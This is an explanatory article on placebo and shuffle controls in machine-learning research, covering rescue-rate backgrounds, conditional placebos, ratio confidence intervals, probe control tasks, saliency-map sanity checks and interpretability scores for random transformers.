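The policy chooses its movements partly at random, and 39–60% of scenes, depending on the task, had different outcomes across three runs. When Sheng and colleagues also fixed the policy's random numbers, all three runs had the same outcome in each of 100 hammer scenes, so the simulator did not cause the differences.

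The background arises because the rescue rate counts only attempts that failed the first time. Some of those failures were bad luck, so a second attempt often succeeds. On the hammer task, 46% of the uncorrected attempts failed, and 43.2% of those succeeded on the rerun, which is 19.9% of all attempts. Of the 54% that had succeeded, 36.8% failed on the rerun, which is also 19.9% of all attempts. The overall success rate therefore has no background on average, while the rescue rate has a background of 43%. A researcher who can choose the metric can avoid this problem by also counting the successes that the correction turns into failures.

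The placebo would also help more than the correction on the hammer task. A robot that could recognise a failure, reset the scene and try again would gain about 19.9 points, compared with 13.5 from the correction. Sheng and colleagues didn't test this, because their system could neither detect a failed attempt nor put the objects back.

The uncorrected success rate on the hammer task varied by 14.5 points over eleven launches of the evaluation with identical code and scenes, compared with about 9 points expected from chance if the runs were independent. The cause is unknown, but a placebo run from an earlier launch could differ from the corrected runs by more than the effect itself.

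### Features that follow known measurements

New features often overlap with measurements the researcher already has. They may then improve a score without adding information, because they give the model another version of something it was using badly. An ordinary shuffle removes this overlap along with the new information, so it underestimates how much the score can improve without new information. A conditional placebo avoids this problem by keeping the overlap.

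Truong (2026), in *Response-Relevant Information Is Not Sufficient for Neural Training-State Equivalence*, used a placebo control to study whether two partly trained networks are in the same state. The networks were small transformers learning to add numbers modulo 97. Truong saved checkpoints during training, then disturbed it by tripling the weight decay, a penalty on large weights, for 200 steps. The response was the difference in log test loss between disturbed and undisturbed training 500 steps after the checkpoint. This response was highly repeatable. After allowing for stable differences between runs, differences between checkpoints accounted for 93% of the variance, and random variation between repeats accounted for the rest.

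The features were 15 descriptors of each checkpoint's weights, representations and gradients. Truong also had three conventional measurements: the overall size of the weights, the training loss and the test loss. These three predicted about 90% of the variance in a typical descriptor. The remaining variance still predicted how far a checkpoint's response would differ from its training run's average, with correlations of 0.33 to 0.46 on held-out runs.

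The main test was whether the descriptors could match checkpoints from different runs. For each checkpoint, a model chose the partner it predicted would respond most similarly, first using only the conventional measurements, then with the descriptors added. The metric was the relative reduction in the difference between the partners' actual responses. Adding the descriptors reduced that difference by 16.1%.

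The conditional placebo had four steps:

1. Predict each descriptor from the three conventional measurements, using a quadratic function.
2. Keep the predicted part of each descriptor in place.
3. Move the unpredicted parts of all 15 descriptors together to checkpoints from runs with a different random seed, using a derangement.
4. Add the two parts together and rerun the whole matching procedure.

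Over 100 shuffles, the median placebo gain was 0.129 and the 95th percentile was 0.219. In 30% of the shuffles, the gain was at least as large as the real one. Descriptors with the wrong unpredicted parts typically did almost as well as the real descriptors, which seemed to improve matching by 16%.

To find the source of this background, Truong ran the same test on two artificial sets of 15 descriptors. One set was pure noise. The other kept the part of the original descriptors that the conventional measurements predict and replaced the rest with random numbers that had the same covariances.

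| Descriptors | Gain before shuffling | Median placebo gain |
|---|---|---|
| Real | 0.161 | 0.110 |
| Predicted part plus random remainder | 0.051 | 0.114 |
| Pure noise | Not reported | 0.031 |

The background is about 0.11 when the descriptors follow the conventional measurements and 0.03 when they don't. An ordinary shuffle of the complete descriptors would probably have given a background closer to 0.03, so the real gain of 0.161 would have looked impressive. The median for the real descriptors also differs from the 0.129 in the main test, so these medians are uncertain by perhaps 0.02.

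Truong also argues that the real descriptors must have some structure that the artificial ones lack, because the real ones gained 0.161 and the second set only 0.051. This comparison is weak because the remainder in the second set is random even before shuffling, which makes its gain of 0.051 much like a single placebo draw. The median placebo gain for that set was more than twice as large, so a different set of random numbers might easily have gained 0.11 or more.

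The conditional placebo depends on an accurate prediction in its first step. If a quadratic function misses part of how the descriptors depend on the conventional measurements, the shuffle removes that part too, and the background is again too low. Truong tried a cubic function and found almost the same amount of structure left over, which makes a large error of this kind less likely.

A real effect may also fail to stand out from the placebo because the test is too insensitive, especially with a null distribution this wide. Truong checked this with a positive control. The injected signal was the part of the response that the conventional measurements couldn't predict. Truong added it to every descriptor at several strengths, measured in standard deviations of the descriptor's unpredicted part, and reran the test each time. The gain fell slightly to 0.142 at a strength of 0.25, then rose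 to 0.176 at 0.5 and 0.272 at 1. The p-value was 0.197 at 0.5 and 0.016 at 1, so the test could reliably detect the signal only at the higher strength.

On a common scale, the detection threshold was 0.710 and the real descriptors' alignment with the response was 0.092. Truong concludes that insensitivity is unlikely to explain the negative result, at least for linear signals above the threshold. That is true of strong signals, but the test would probably have missed one as weak as the descriptors seem to contain. The study is good evidence that the 16% gain is mostly background, but it can't establish that the descriptors are useless for matching.

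### A placebo that keeps part of the effect

A placebo effect can also be large because the placebo still contains some of the real effect. This possibility is central to a dispute about whether language models make scientists more productive. In 2025, Kusumegi and five co-authors reported in *Science* that researchers posted more preprints after they started using language models. Kusumegi et al. couldn't observe adoption directly, so they dated each researcher's adoption to the first month after ChatGPT's release in which a detector flagged one of that researcher's abstracts as written with a language model.

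*Comment on Scientific production in the era of large language models* (Renault, Bergeaud and Bosquet, 2026) argues that dating adoption by the first flagged paper makes output appear to rise even if language models have no effect. If the detector flags each paper with probability p, a month with n papers has a 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ chance of containing a flagged one. With p = 0.15, this is 15% for one paper and 48% for four, so adoption tends to fall in a productive month. More importantly, the study used the month before adoption as its baseline, and that month tends to be unusually unproductive because it can't contain any flagged papers.

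This artefact is easy to calculate if a researcher's monthly output follows a Poisson distribution with mean μ and each paper is flagged at random with probability p. The monthly counts of flagged and unflagged papers are then independent, with means pμ and (1 − p)μ. Months without flagged papers therefore average (1 − p)μ papers, while the months after adoption, which may include flagged papers, average μ. The study estimates effects as logarithms of ratios, so the artefact is ln[μ/((1 − p)μ)], or −ln(1 − p).

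Renault and colleagues simulated 100,000 researchers whose monthly output varied at random around a fixed personal average, so adoption had no effect on it. The study's method found a significant positive effect in 99.8% of cases, compared with 4.9% when adoption dates were random. They then reconstructed the original analysis from preprint data and ran three placebos, all of which dated adoption to the first flagged paper:

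- **Random flags** marked papers without regard to their content. The average effect was 0.30.
- **Keyword flags** marked abstracts containing "data", "paper" or "find". The average effect was 0.37.
- **An earlier period** used the real detector on papers from 2020 to mid-2022, before ChatGPT existed. The average effect was 0.11.

The real detector gave 0.36, or about 43% more papers. Renault and colleagues claim only that this pattern isn't evidence that language models affect productivity, not that the models have no effect. According to RITM, Renault's research centre, the journal *PNAS* has since published the comment, with a further placebo that inverts the treatment.

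Kusumegi, Yang and colleagues (2026) accept in their reply, *A robust association between LLM use and scientific productivity*, that the artefact exists, but argue that a matching placebo does not establish a null effect. If language models do raise output, researchers who adopt them write more papers and are therefore more likely to receive a random flag, often around the time their output rises. The placebo group then contains too many real adopters, and its estimated effect includes part of the effect of real adoption. In the data, real adopters were over-represented in the placebo groups by a factor of about 1.3 to 1.5, and the over-representation persisted among researchers with similar output before ChatGPT.

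The over-representation shows that the placebo groups are not independent of real adoption, but it doesn't show that language models caused the over-representation. Someone who wrote more papers in 2023 for any other reason would also be more likely to receive both kinds of flag. Matching researchers on their output in 2020 and 2021 doesn't remove this connection.

The results for random flags fit both accounts. Renault and colleagues tried three flag rates, and each gave a larger effect than the Poisson formula predicts.

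| Share of papers flagged at random | Artefact predicted by the formula | Effect in the real data |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.11 | 0.16 |
| 20% | 0.22 | 0.31 |
| 30% | 0.36 | 0.44 |

The excess could be the contamination that Kusumegi and colleagues describe. It could equally arise because researchers post papers in bursts, so their output varies more than a Poisson distribution predicts, which makes the artefact larger.

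The table also shows that a placebo must flag papers as often as the detector does. In Kusumegi and colleagues' data, the detector flagged 14.7% of papers at its standard threshold and 5.4% at a stricter one. Its effect exceeded that of a placebo with random flags at the same rates by 0.119 (95% interval 0.068 to 0.169) at the standard threshold and 0.183 (0.121 to 0.244) at the stricter one. If the placebo contains some of the real effect, these differences understate it.

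Kusumegi and colleagues describe the artefact as small relative to the association they measured. That seems right only for the stricter threshold, where the formula gives an artefact of 0.06. At the standard threshold, the formula gives 0.16, which is more than the remaining 0.119.

The reply also includes analyses that avoid the artificially low baseline month. In one, researchers identified as adopters from their 2023 papers had higher output in the first half of 2024 than in the first half of 2022, by 17.3% at the standard threshold and 25.1% at the stricter one. The same comparison on data from before ChatGPT gave −0.9% and 0.0%. It has no control group, so a general rise in the number of preprints could explain part of the increase. In another analysis, equal shares of papers were flagged from those with the highest and the lowest detector scores. When each share was 0.2% of papers,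 the estimated effects differed by 15.3%, which the flag rate can't explain. Kusumegi and colleagues don't claim that any of these associations is causal, since researchers who adopt language models may differ from those who don't.

Of the critics' three placebos, only the one from the earlier period cannot contain an effect of ChatGPT. It also gave the smallest estimate, but Renault and colleagues point out that the detector flagged fewer papers in those years, which shrinks the artefact. Randomly flagging papers from before ChatGPT at the detector's later rate would avoid this shrinkage, and no researcher in the placebo group could have used ChatGPT.

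## How is the ratio of real to placebo effects computed and read?

The real-to-placebo ratio is the real effect divided by the placebo effect. It is easy to quote but the least stable of four common ways to compare the two effects. The others are the difference between the effects, the standardised distance of the real effect from the null distribution, and the p-value.

In the example with a real effect of 12 points, the mean placebo effect is 1 point. Suppose the placebo effects from 999 shuffles have a standard deviation of 1 point, and none reaches 12 points.

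| Summary | Calculation | Result | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Difference | 12 − 1 | 11 points | How much of the gain disappears when the features belong to other examples? |
| Ratio | 12 / 1 | 12 | How many times larger is the real effect than the average placebo effect? |
| Standardised distance | (12 − 1) / 1 | 11 | How far is the real effect from the average placebo effect, compared with the spread between shuffles? |
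| p-value | (1 + 0) / (1 + 999) | 0.001 | If the null hypothesis were true, how likely would the real effect be to rank this high? |

The difference and the standardised distance are both 11 only because the assumed standard deviation is 1 point. With a standard deviation of 4 points, the difference and the ratio would stay the same, but the standardised distance would fall to 2.75, and about three of the 999 shuffles would probably reach 12 points. The ratio alone therefore cannot show whether luck could explain the result.

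The standardised distance grows with the size of the test set, so it doesn't measure how useful the features are. With the same 12-point gain, a test set four times as large would roughly halve the standard deviation and double the distance to about 22. Converting the distance to a p-value with a normal distribution is also risky. A distance of 11 would give a p-value below 10⁻²⁷, but 999 shuffles can't show that the null distribution is still normal that far into the tail.

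The ratio also depends on which summary statistic of the placebo effects is in the denominator. It is 12 with the mean and 4.5 with the 95th percentile, which is about 2.6 points if the placebo effects are normally distributed.

### Why 11/12 of the effect need not be signal

A ratio of 12 means that 11/12 of the gain is signal and 1/12 is background only if the shuffle removes nothing but signal and if signal and background are additive. If the new features merely reveal which hospital each patient attended, the ratio can still be 12 even though none of the gain is the intended signal.

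The real score is often not the sum of signal and background. In the earlier chemistry example, the best of 50 unrelated descriptors typically reached an r² of 0.19. Suppose one descriptor does predict toxicity, with an r² of 0.50. The search selects it, so the real score is about 0.50, and chance correlations among the other 49 contribute nothing. The ratio is 2.6, which would imply that only 62% of the score is signal, when all of it is.

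The calculation can give more than 100%. If the researcher shuffles the new features only at test time and the placebo effect is −5 points, the "signal" is 17/12, or 142%, of the effect.

### Intervals that never end

Suppose the researcher ran only one shuffle. Its placebo effect of 1 point has a standard error of 1 point, so the 95% interval for the mean placebo effect runs from −0.96 to 2.96. Dividing the real effect of 12 points by these limits gives ratios of −12.5 and 4.1. As the placebo effect gets closer to zero, the ratio grows without limit, positive if the placebo effect is above zero and negative if it is below. The data are therefore compatible with any ratio above 4.1 or below −12.5, but with none in between.

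Fieller's method also allows for error in the real effect. As *Methods for confidence interval estimation of a ratio parameter* explains, it turns the ratio into a sum, which is easier to handle. Let R and P be the estimated real and placebo effects, with standard errors s_R and s_P. If θ is the true ratio, then R − θP should be zero apart from error. The method keeps every θ for which

(R − θP)² ≤ 1.96² (s_R² + θ²s_P²)

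This version assumes independent errors, but real and placebo runs usually share test examples, so a full calculation needs a covariance term. With R = 12, P = 1 and both standard errors equal to 1, the solution is every θ above 4.0 or below −12.4.

The delta method and the simple bootstrap are more familiar and always give a finite interval, but here both intervals are badly wrong. The delta method, which approximates the ratio as a straight-line function of R and P, gives −11.6 to 35.6. The simple bootstrap, which redraws R and P many times and takes the middle 95% of the ratios, gives about −110 to 122. Both intervals include 1, which would mean equal real and placebo effects, even though the effects differ by 11 points with a standard error of only 1.4. Both also exclude 1,000, which is consistent with the data.

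Refining these methods will not help as long as they always give finite limits. *A Geometric Approach to Confidence Sets for Ratios* (2007) cites proofs that any method unable to give unbounded limits can miss its stated confidence level by an arbitrarily large amount. *Ratios* (2007), a guide to the subject, makes an exception for a bootstrap by Hwang, which can give unbounded limits because it resamples the standardised gap between R and θP instead of the ratio.

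The guide also states that Fieller's interval is bounded if and only if the denominator differs significantly from zero. In placebo controls, the denominator is the placebo effect, which should be near zero in a clean pipeline, so the ratio becomes harder to estimate as the pipeline improves.

More shuffles narrow the ratio's interval if the true placebo background is not zero. With 100 shuffles, the standard error of the mean placebo effect falls to 0.1 and the interval becomes 9.3 to 15.6. This interval accounts only for random variation between shuffles, and a different set of examples might have a different background. If the true background is zero, the interval will be unbounded about 95% of the time, regardless of the number of shuffles.

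Health economists have the same problem when they divide a treatment's extra cost by its extra benefit. *Regression methods for cost-effectiveness analysis with different censoring times or terminating events* describes this ratio as ill-defined when the true benefit is near zero, and recommends examining the joint distribution of costs and benefits. For a placebo control, that would mean plotting the real effect against the placebo effect instead of dividing one by the other.

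### The ratio depends on the scale

The 12-point example gives very different ratios depending on where the scale starts. The table assumes that guessing gets 50% right.

| Scale | Real | Placebo | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 72% | 61% | 1.2 |
| Accuracy above guessing | 22 points | 11 points | 2.0 |
| Gain over the basic facts | 12 points | 1 point | 12 |
| Gain in log odds | 0.539 | 0.042 | 12.9 |

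The ratio of 12 is the most relevant to a claim about the new features because it leaves out the accuracy reached with the basic facts alone. But two papers with the same results may report different ratios, one giving 1.2 for accuracy and the other 12 for gains.

Nonlinear transformations of the metric can also change the ratio. A real correlation of 0.6 is three times a placebo correlation of 0.2, but if the researcher reports r² instead, the ratio is nine. The p-value is the same for r and r² when all the correlations are positive, because squaring them doesn't change their order.

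### Control tasks for probes

Whether researchers use differences or ratios has affected what they conclude about language models. A probe may predict parts of speech from a model's internal vectors because the vectors encode grammar, or because the probe has memorised each word's usual tag. To separate these explanations, Hewitt and Liang (2019) gave each word in the vocabulary a random tag that stayed the same wherever the word occurred (*Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*). A probe can learn these tags only by recognising each word and memorising its tag.

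Selectivity is accuracy on the real tags minus accuracy on the control tags. On the first layer of ELMo, a language model from 2018, a linear probe got 97.2% of real tags and 71.2% of control tags right, for a selectivity of 26.0 points. A small neural network with 1,000 hidden units had nearly the same accuracy on the real tags, 97.3%, but got 92.8% of the control tags right, so its selectivity was only 4.5 points. Shrinking its hidden layer to 10 units raised selectivity to 16.6 points, with accuracy on the real tags at 97.2%.

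Selectivity also reversed the ranking of ELMo's first and second layers. Linear probes were slightly more accurate on the first (97.2% against 96.6%) but more selective on the second (31.4 against 26.0). Hewitt and Liang suggest that the first layer's accuracy advantage may come from word identity, which probes can read more easily there.

However, the second layer's advantage disappears if we compare the errors as a ratio. On the first layer, the probe got 2.8% of real tags and 28.8% of control tags wrong, so its error rate was 90.3% lower on real tags than on control tags. On the second layer, the error rates were 3.4% and 34.8%, a reduction of 90.2%.

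Liétard, Abdou and Søgaard (2021), in *Do Language Models Know the Way to Rome?*, use this kind of ratio because some of their probes predict quantities, such as a city's coordinates, and have no accuracy to subtract. They permute the targets ten times, average the control errors and calculate

probe error reduction = 1 − (error on real targets / error on permuted targets)

A score of 1 means perfect predictions, and 0 means the probe does no better than on permuted targets. Word2Vec, an older model that gives each word one fixed vector, scored 0.666 on city coordinates with a neural probe, so its average error in kilometres was a third of the control error.

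The paper uses squared error for population, which makes the reductions look larger. With the same type of probe, BERT scored 0.479 for city coordinates and 0.694 for city populations. Taking square roots of the population errors lowers the population score to about 0.45, so it is unclear which property the probe predicts better.

A high error on the placebo can also raise this score. When a linear probe predicted the populations of countries, GPT-2 had the largest error of the six models on the real populations but also the highest error reduction, at 0.372, because its error on the permuted populations was even larger. With only 249 countries and territories, the probe probably overfitted the permuted populations and did worse than if it had always predicted the average.

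### Description length

Accuracy measures only how well a probe does after training. Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, also count how hard the task was to learn. They imagine a sender who knows the tags and a receiver who has only the model's vectors, and ask how many bits the sender needs to transmit the tags. One version works as follows:

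1. The sender transmits the first small block of tags without a probe, at log₂K bits per tag, where K is the number of possible tags.
2. Sender and receiver train identical probes on that block.
3. The sender uses the probe to encode the next block. A tag to which the probe gives probability p costs −log₂p bits, so good predictions are cheap.
4. They retrain on all the tags sent so far and continue until none are left.

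If the vectors have a clear relation to the tags, the probe learns it from the first few blocks, and the rest take few bits to send. If it has to memorise each word, it makes mistakes for much longer, and these add many bits. In another version, the sender transmits the probe's weights as well as the tags, so a complicated probe takes more bits. The table gives description lengths for this second version, which agreed closely with the first.

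| ELMo layer | Accuracy, real / control | Kilobits, real / control | Ratio of lengths, control to real |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (no context) | 93.7% / 96.3% | 163 / 267 | 1.6 |
| 1 | 97.5% / 91.9% | 85 / 470 | 5.5 |
| 2 | 97.3% / 89.4% | 103 / 612 | 5.9 |

On layer 1, the accuracies differ by less than 6 points, but the control tags take 5.5 times as many bits. Over about 950,000 training words, this comes to 0.49 bits per word for the control tags and 0.09 for the real ones. The method also removes unneeded neurons from the probe, which left 35 neurons in the last hidden layer for the real tags and 260 for the control tags.

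Layer 2 has the highest ratio, but its real tags take more bits than those of layer 1. Its ratio is higher because the control tags are harder to learn from layer 2. Voita and Titov judge the layers by the number of bits the real tags take, so they rank layer 1 first.

On layer 0, accuracy was higher for the control tags than for the real ones in eight of ten probe settings, while description length always favoured the real tags. Higher control accuracy should be expected on this layer because it represents each word without its context, and the word alone determines its control tag but not always its real one, since "love" can be a noun or a verb. Voita and Titov treat the higher control accuracy as a failure of accuracy as a measure, but accuracy correctly shows which tags the layer determines better, while description length shows which are easier to learn.

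### Objections to control tasks

*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues, 2020) objects that control tasks remove this ambiguity and so don't resemble language. The best possible solution to a control task is a lookup table that returns each word's tag from the training data and guesses the most common tag for new words. Choosing probes for high selectivity therefore favours those that are bad at memorising, although memory is part of knowing a language.

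They argue that a probe should estimate how much information the vectors contain about the tags. Any probe gives a lower bound on this quantity, apart from sampling error, so the most accurate probe gives the best estimate, however complex it is. For a baseline, they leave the tags alone and use a "control function" to replace each contextual vector with one that depends only on the word. This is much like a conditional placebo, since it keeps word identity and removes context.

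English part-of-speech tags had 3.61 bits of uncertainty. Fixed word vectors reduced this to 0.39 bits, and BERT's contextual vectors reduced it to 0.23. The difference of 0.16 bits is 4.4% of the original uncertainty, which is the figure in the paper, but 41% of what remained once the word was known. The paper's percentage is small mostly because the word alone removes most of the uncertainty.

If no two sentences produce the same vectors, a perfect probe could recover each sentence from its vectors. BERT's vectors would then contain exactly as much information about grammar as the original text, and probing couldn't reveal anything about BERT. Pimentel and colleagues accept this consequence of the argument for using the most accurate probe, and conclude that researchers need a better definition of how easy information is to extract. Hewitt and Liang wanted to measure something close to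 ease of extraction, so the objection seems stronger against the selectivity formula than against what it was meant to measure.

In *Probing via Prompting*, Li, Cotterell and Sachan (2022) tested the assumption that control accuracy can come only from the probe. They compared two ordinary probes with a method that adds trained vectors to the start of GPT-2's input and has GPT-2 itself produce the tag. They then repeated the comparison on a GPT-2 with random weights.

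| Method | Real tags | Control tags | Selectivity | Real tags, random weights | Control tags, random weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 94.3% | 74.5% | 19.8 | 13.1% | 7.7% |
| Neural probe | 94.0% | 69.6% | 24.4 | 47.9% | 45.7% |
| Linear probe | 89.6% | 48.8% | 40.8 | 38.8% | 35.8% |

Control accuracy fell for every method when the weights were random, so it depends on the vectors as well as the probe. Subtracting control accuracy therefore removes part of what the vectors contribute, such as how clearly they identify each word.

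The two baselines also rank the methods differently. Prompting has the lowest selectivity, which suggests that it learns the most by itself, but also the lowest accuracy with random weights, which suggests that it learns the least. Li and colleagues trust the random-weight result. But that comparison is unfair to ordinary probes because prompting uses GPT-2 as the classifier. Randomising the weights therefore disables both the classifier and the vectors, while an ordinary probe keeps its own working classifier.

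### A ratio of 22 in a steering study

In *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features*, Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen (2026) looked for parts of a small language model, Qwen3-1.7B, that were more active when it answered introspective questions than when it explained practical tasks such as cooking soup. They used a sparse autoencoder, which describes the model's internal activity as a combination of about 32,000 components, few of them active at once. Their statistic was the largest difference in any component's average activity between the two kinds of response.

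The real maximum was 31.55. In 200 random divisions of the answers, the maximum averaged 1.43, with a 95% interval of 0.60 to 3.34. The ratio of the real maximum to the random one is 22 using the mean, but 9.4 using the upper end of the interval. None of the random divisions reached the real value, so the p-value was 1/201.

A z-score would have been misleading here. To rank the components, the study divides each difference by the standard deviation of the differences across all components. After a shuffle, nearly all the differences are close to zero, so this standard deviation is very small and the largest z-score can be very large. With invented standard deviations of 1 for the real data and 0.03 for a shuffle, the z-scores would be about 32 and 48. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen report that the z-scored statistic looked larger with random labels, so they used the raw difference for the test.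 The standardised distance at the start of this section avoids the problem because it divides by a single number, the spread between shuffles.

The ratio of 22 also belongs to a different component from the one the study mainly examines, which had a difference of 11.87, or 8.3 times the placebo mean. Both ratios may be too high, because the model gave 100 answers to each of 40 questions and the shuffle moved the answers individually. Keeping each question's answers together would probably produce larger placebo differences. The null hypothesis was also easy to reject, since few people would expect identical activity for soup recipes and questions about consciousness.

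### A ratio of 35 with a tiny denominator

In an informal experiment described on an online forum, a researcher trained a sparse autoencoder on another small model, Gemma-2-2B. Removing the 50 components most associated with repeated text lowered the model's accuracy at continuing a repeated sequence by 10.1 points, compared with less than 1 point for 50 random components. The researcher described the effect as about 35 times the random baseline.

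A ratio of 35 implies a baseline of about 0.3 points. The test had 2,000 sequences, so the real effect was about 202 sequences and the baseline about six. The ratio would have been 67 with a baseline of three sequences and 17 with a baseline of twelve. The difference between the real effect and the baseline would have stayed between 9.5 and 10 points, so it is a much better summary than the ratio.

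The baseline was also almost certain to be small. The autoencoder has 16,384 components, of which 100 are active at a time, so a random set of 50 contains only 0.3 active components on average. Removing inactive components has no effect. The 50 chosen components had high scores because they were active on repeated text. Random components matched for activity would have been a fairer placebo and would probably have given a lower ratio.

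### A ratio of six that reversed

*When Does the Real Wiring Win?* (Liu, 2026) examines computer models built from the wiring diagram of a fruit fly's brain. Researchers often compare such models with versions with shuffled wiring to test whether the real wiring matters. But the diagram doesn't include properties such as how easily each type of cell fires. Researchers may adjust these until the model with the real wiring works, then use the same settings for the shuffled versions, which favours the real wiring.

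To measure this bias, Liu labelled one shuffled wiring "real" and compared it with other shuffled versions in the same way. In a model of the fly's learning centre, the wiring labelled "real" had an average advantage of 0.016 in memory accuracy. The actual wiring had an advantage of 0.091, almost six times as large.

That ratio is very uncertain because Liu's interval for the placebo bias, −0.002 to 0.034, includes zero. Even if the real effect were exactly 0.091, the ratio could be anything above 2.7 or below about −45.

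The placebo couldn't detect a larger problem. The real wiring still had an advantage of 0.093 when Liu tuned each wiring separately, but it did worse by 0.092 when Liu allowed only settings consistent with independent data on which cells are most excitable. At the proportion of active cells that brain imaging suggests, the model with the real wiring learned adequately in only 1 of 120 settings. The model is therefore probably missing something, so the real wiring's worse performance under the restricted settings doesn't show that the fly's wiring is bad for learning.

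In Liu's model of the fly's sense of direction, the ratio was smaller but the result held up better. The real wiring scored 0.415 higher than one kind of shuffled wiring on a memory measure, only 2.3 times the placebo bias of 0.184. It still scored higher, 0.88 to 0.75, when Liu tuned each wiring separately. There were no independent data to restrict the settings further, so this result had one fewer test to pass.

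### What to report beside a ratio

Readers need the underlying numbers to check a ratio. This table shows a full report for the 12-point example. The calculations assume that the real effect has a standard error of 1 point and that errors are independent. The intervals treat the examples as fixed when estimating the placebo mean.

| Item | 12-point example |
|---|---|
| Scale | Gain in held-out accuracy over the basic facts, in percentage points |
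| Real effect | 12 points (95% interval 10.0 to 14.0) |
| Placebo effects | Mean 1.0, standard deviation 1.0, 95th percentile 2.6, from 999 shuffles |
| What the shuffle kept | The new features' distributions and correlations, and the link between the basic facts and the outcome |
| Difference | 11 points (9.0 to 13.0) |
| p-value | 0.001, the smallest possible with 999 shuffles |
| Ratio to the placebo mean | 12 (9.9 to 14.1) |

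If the interval for the mean placebo effect includes zero, it is better to leave the ratio out and report the difference.

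## Which interpretability and explanation metrics have failed a placebo control?

Automated interpretability scores have been similar for trained and random language models, and three common measures of explanation quality usually rate a shuffled explanation above the intact one. In most of these studies, the researcher replaces something learned from data, such as a model's weights, a dictionary of features or an explanation, and leaves the inputs and scoring procedure unchanged. If the score barely changes, it can't be evidence that the learned part is good.

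### Saliency maps from random networks

A saliency map is meant to mark the pixels that mattered most to an image classifier's decision. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) tested whether such maps depend on the classifier at all. In one test, the researchers replaced the trained weights with random ones, layer by layer from the output down, and compared the new maps with the original. In the other, they shuffled the training labels, trained a new network until it had memorised more than 95% of them, and compared its maps with those of a network trained on the true labels.

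Maps made from plain gradients, which measure how much the output changes when a pixel changes slightly, changed substantially in both tests, as did GradCAM maps. Maps from Guided Backpropagation and Guided GradCAM hardly changed when the weights became random. They looked much like the output of an edge detector, which uses neither a model nor training data.

For some methods, the result depended on how the team compared the maps. Integrated gradients and a simpler related method multiply a gradient by the input, so the outline of a bird was still visible after the team had randomized several blocks of the network. But the signs of the pixel values had changed, so the rank correlation with the original map dropped to zero almost immediately if the team kept the signs, but not if they ignored them.

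Binder, Weber and colleagues (2023), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, argue that the test can show whether an explanation responds to random weights, but can't rank explanation methods. One reason is that it rewards noise. A common similarity measure, SSIM, includes the factor

(2σ_AB + C) / (σ_A² + σ_B² + C)

where σ_AB is the covariance between the two maps, σ_A² and σ_B² are their variances, and C is a small constant. If the maps are unrelated, the covariance is zero and the factor is close to zero. A method that drew a new random map every time would therefore get an excellent result. Gradient maps are noisy, which may be part of why they did well.

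The other reason is that a partly randomised network still contains much of the original. Its lower layers are intact, and strong activations there tend to dominate the later layers. Suppose a neuron uses random weights to combine two groups with the same number of activations, and those in one group are at least ten times as large as those in the other. By Binder and colleagues' theorem, the small activations will outweigh a positive contribution from the large ones at most about 3% of the time. Some networks also have skip connections, which carry activity past a layer unchanged. When the team randomised a single layer of such a network, its scores for 1,000 classes still correlated with the original scores. A faithful explanation of that network should also stay similar, but the test would penalise the explanation for this similarity.

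Binder and colleagues also found that Guided Backpropagation did better than gradient methods in an occlusion test, which blurs the regions a map marks as important and measures how much the classifier's confidence drops. They accept that this test also has a weakness, because blurred images are unlike those the classifier normally processes.

*A Fresh Look at Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Hedström, Weber and colleagues, 2024) revises the randomisation test in two ways. The first averages the maps over 50 slightly altered copies of each image, which removes much of the noise before the comparison. The second randomises the whole network at once and calculates the relative rise in the map's entropy, a measure of disorder. A method that always draws random maps should score about zero on the second test, since its maps are equally disordered before and after the network is randomised.

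The second version changed the rankings considerably and put Guided Backpropagation above the gradient methods, but it still ranked a few established methods below random maps in some settings. Hedström and colleagues also scored each test's reliability, with 1 as a perfect score. Averaged over their 16 combinations of dataset, network and explanation methods, the original test scored 0.61 and the revisions 0.62 and 0.65, so the revisions helped only a little. Every explanation method they tried gave explanations that changed to some degree when the weights were randomized, so all of them would pass a test that only checked for any change.

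### Interpretability scores for random transformers

A sparse autoencoder rebuilds a model's internal activity from a few active components, called latents. Its encoder calculates how active each latent is, and its decoder gives each latent a direction, the pattern of activity it adds to the reconstruction.

There are too many latents to check by hand, so researchers score them automatically. A language model reads passages in which a latent is active and writes a description of what they have in common. It then uses the description to identify, from a set of passages with some words marked, those in which the marked words activated the latent. If it does this well, the latent counts as interpretable.

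Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, applied this procedure to Pythia language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They trained autoencoders on five versions of each model and used a 70-billion-parameter Llama model to score 100 latents from each autoencoder. The metric was AUROC, where 0.5 is chance. A token is a word or part of a word, and its embedding is the vector that represents it at the model's input.

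| Version | Token embeddings | Other weights | Interpretability score for the largest model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained | Learned | Learned | Above chance |
| Randomised except embeddings | Learned | Random, with the mean and variance of the learned weights | Similar to trained |
| Fully randomised | Random, but fixed for each token | Random, with the mean and variance of the learned weights | Similar to trained |
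| Untrained | Initial values | Initial values | Similar to trained |
| Noise control | A new random vector each time a token occurs | Learned | Near chance |

The noise control in the last row kept all the learned weights above the embeddings and still scored near chance, while untrained models scored about as well as the trained one. The interpretability score therefore depends much more on each token having a consistent vector than on anything the model has learned.

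The failure is less complete in small models. At 70 million parameters, the random versions scored relatively low, and the gap between them and the trained versions narrowed as the models grew. This fits an earlier result, cited by Heap and colleagues, in which Bricken and colleagues could easily tell trained from random one-layer transformers by their interpretability scores.

Trained and random models were also closer to each other on measures of reconstruction quality than either was to the noise control. The interpretability score was insensitive to the quality of the autoencoder. Heap and colleagues tried a very small autoencoder on the billion-parameter model, with only four latents active at a time. It reconstructed the activity much worse, but its latents scored about the same on interpretability.

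One measure did separate trained from random models. For each latent, Heap and colleagues calculated how its activation was spread over different tokens:

H = −Σ p_t log p_t

where p_t is the share of the latent's total activation that falls on token t. A latent that responds to only one token has an entropy of zero. If the activation is spread evenly over eight tokens, the entropy is 3 bits (using base-2 logarithms). In trained models, entropy rose from the early layers to the later ones. In the random models it was generally lower and did not rise in this way.

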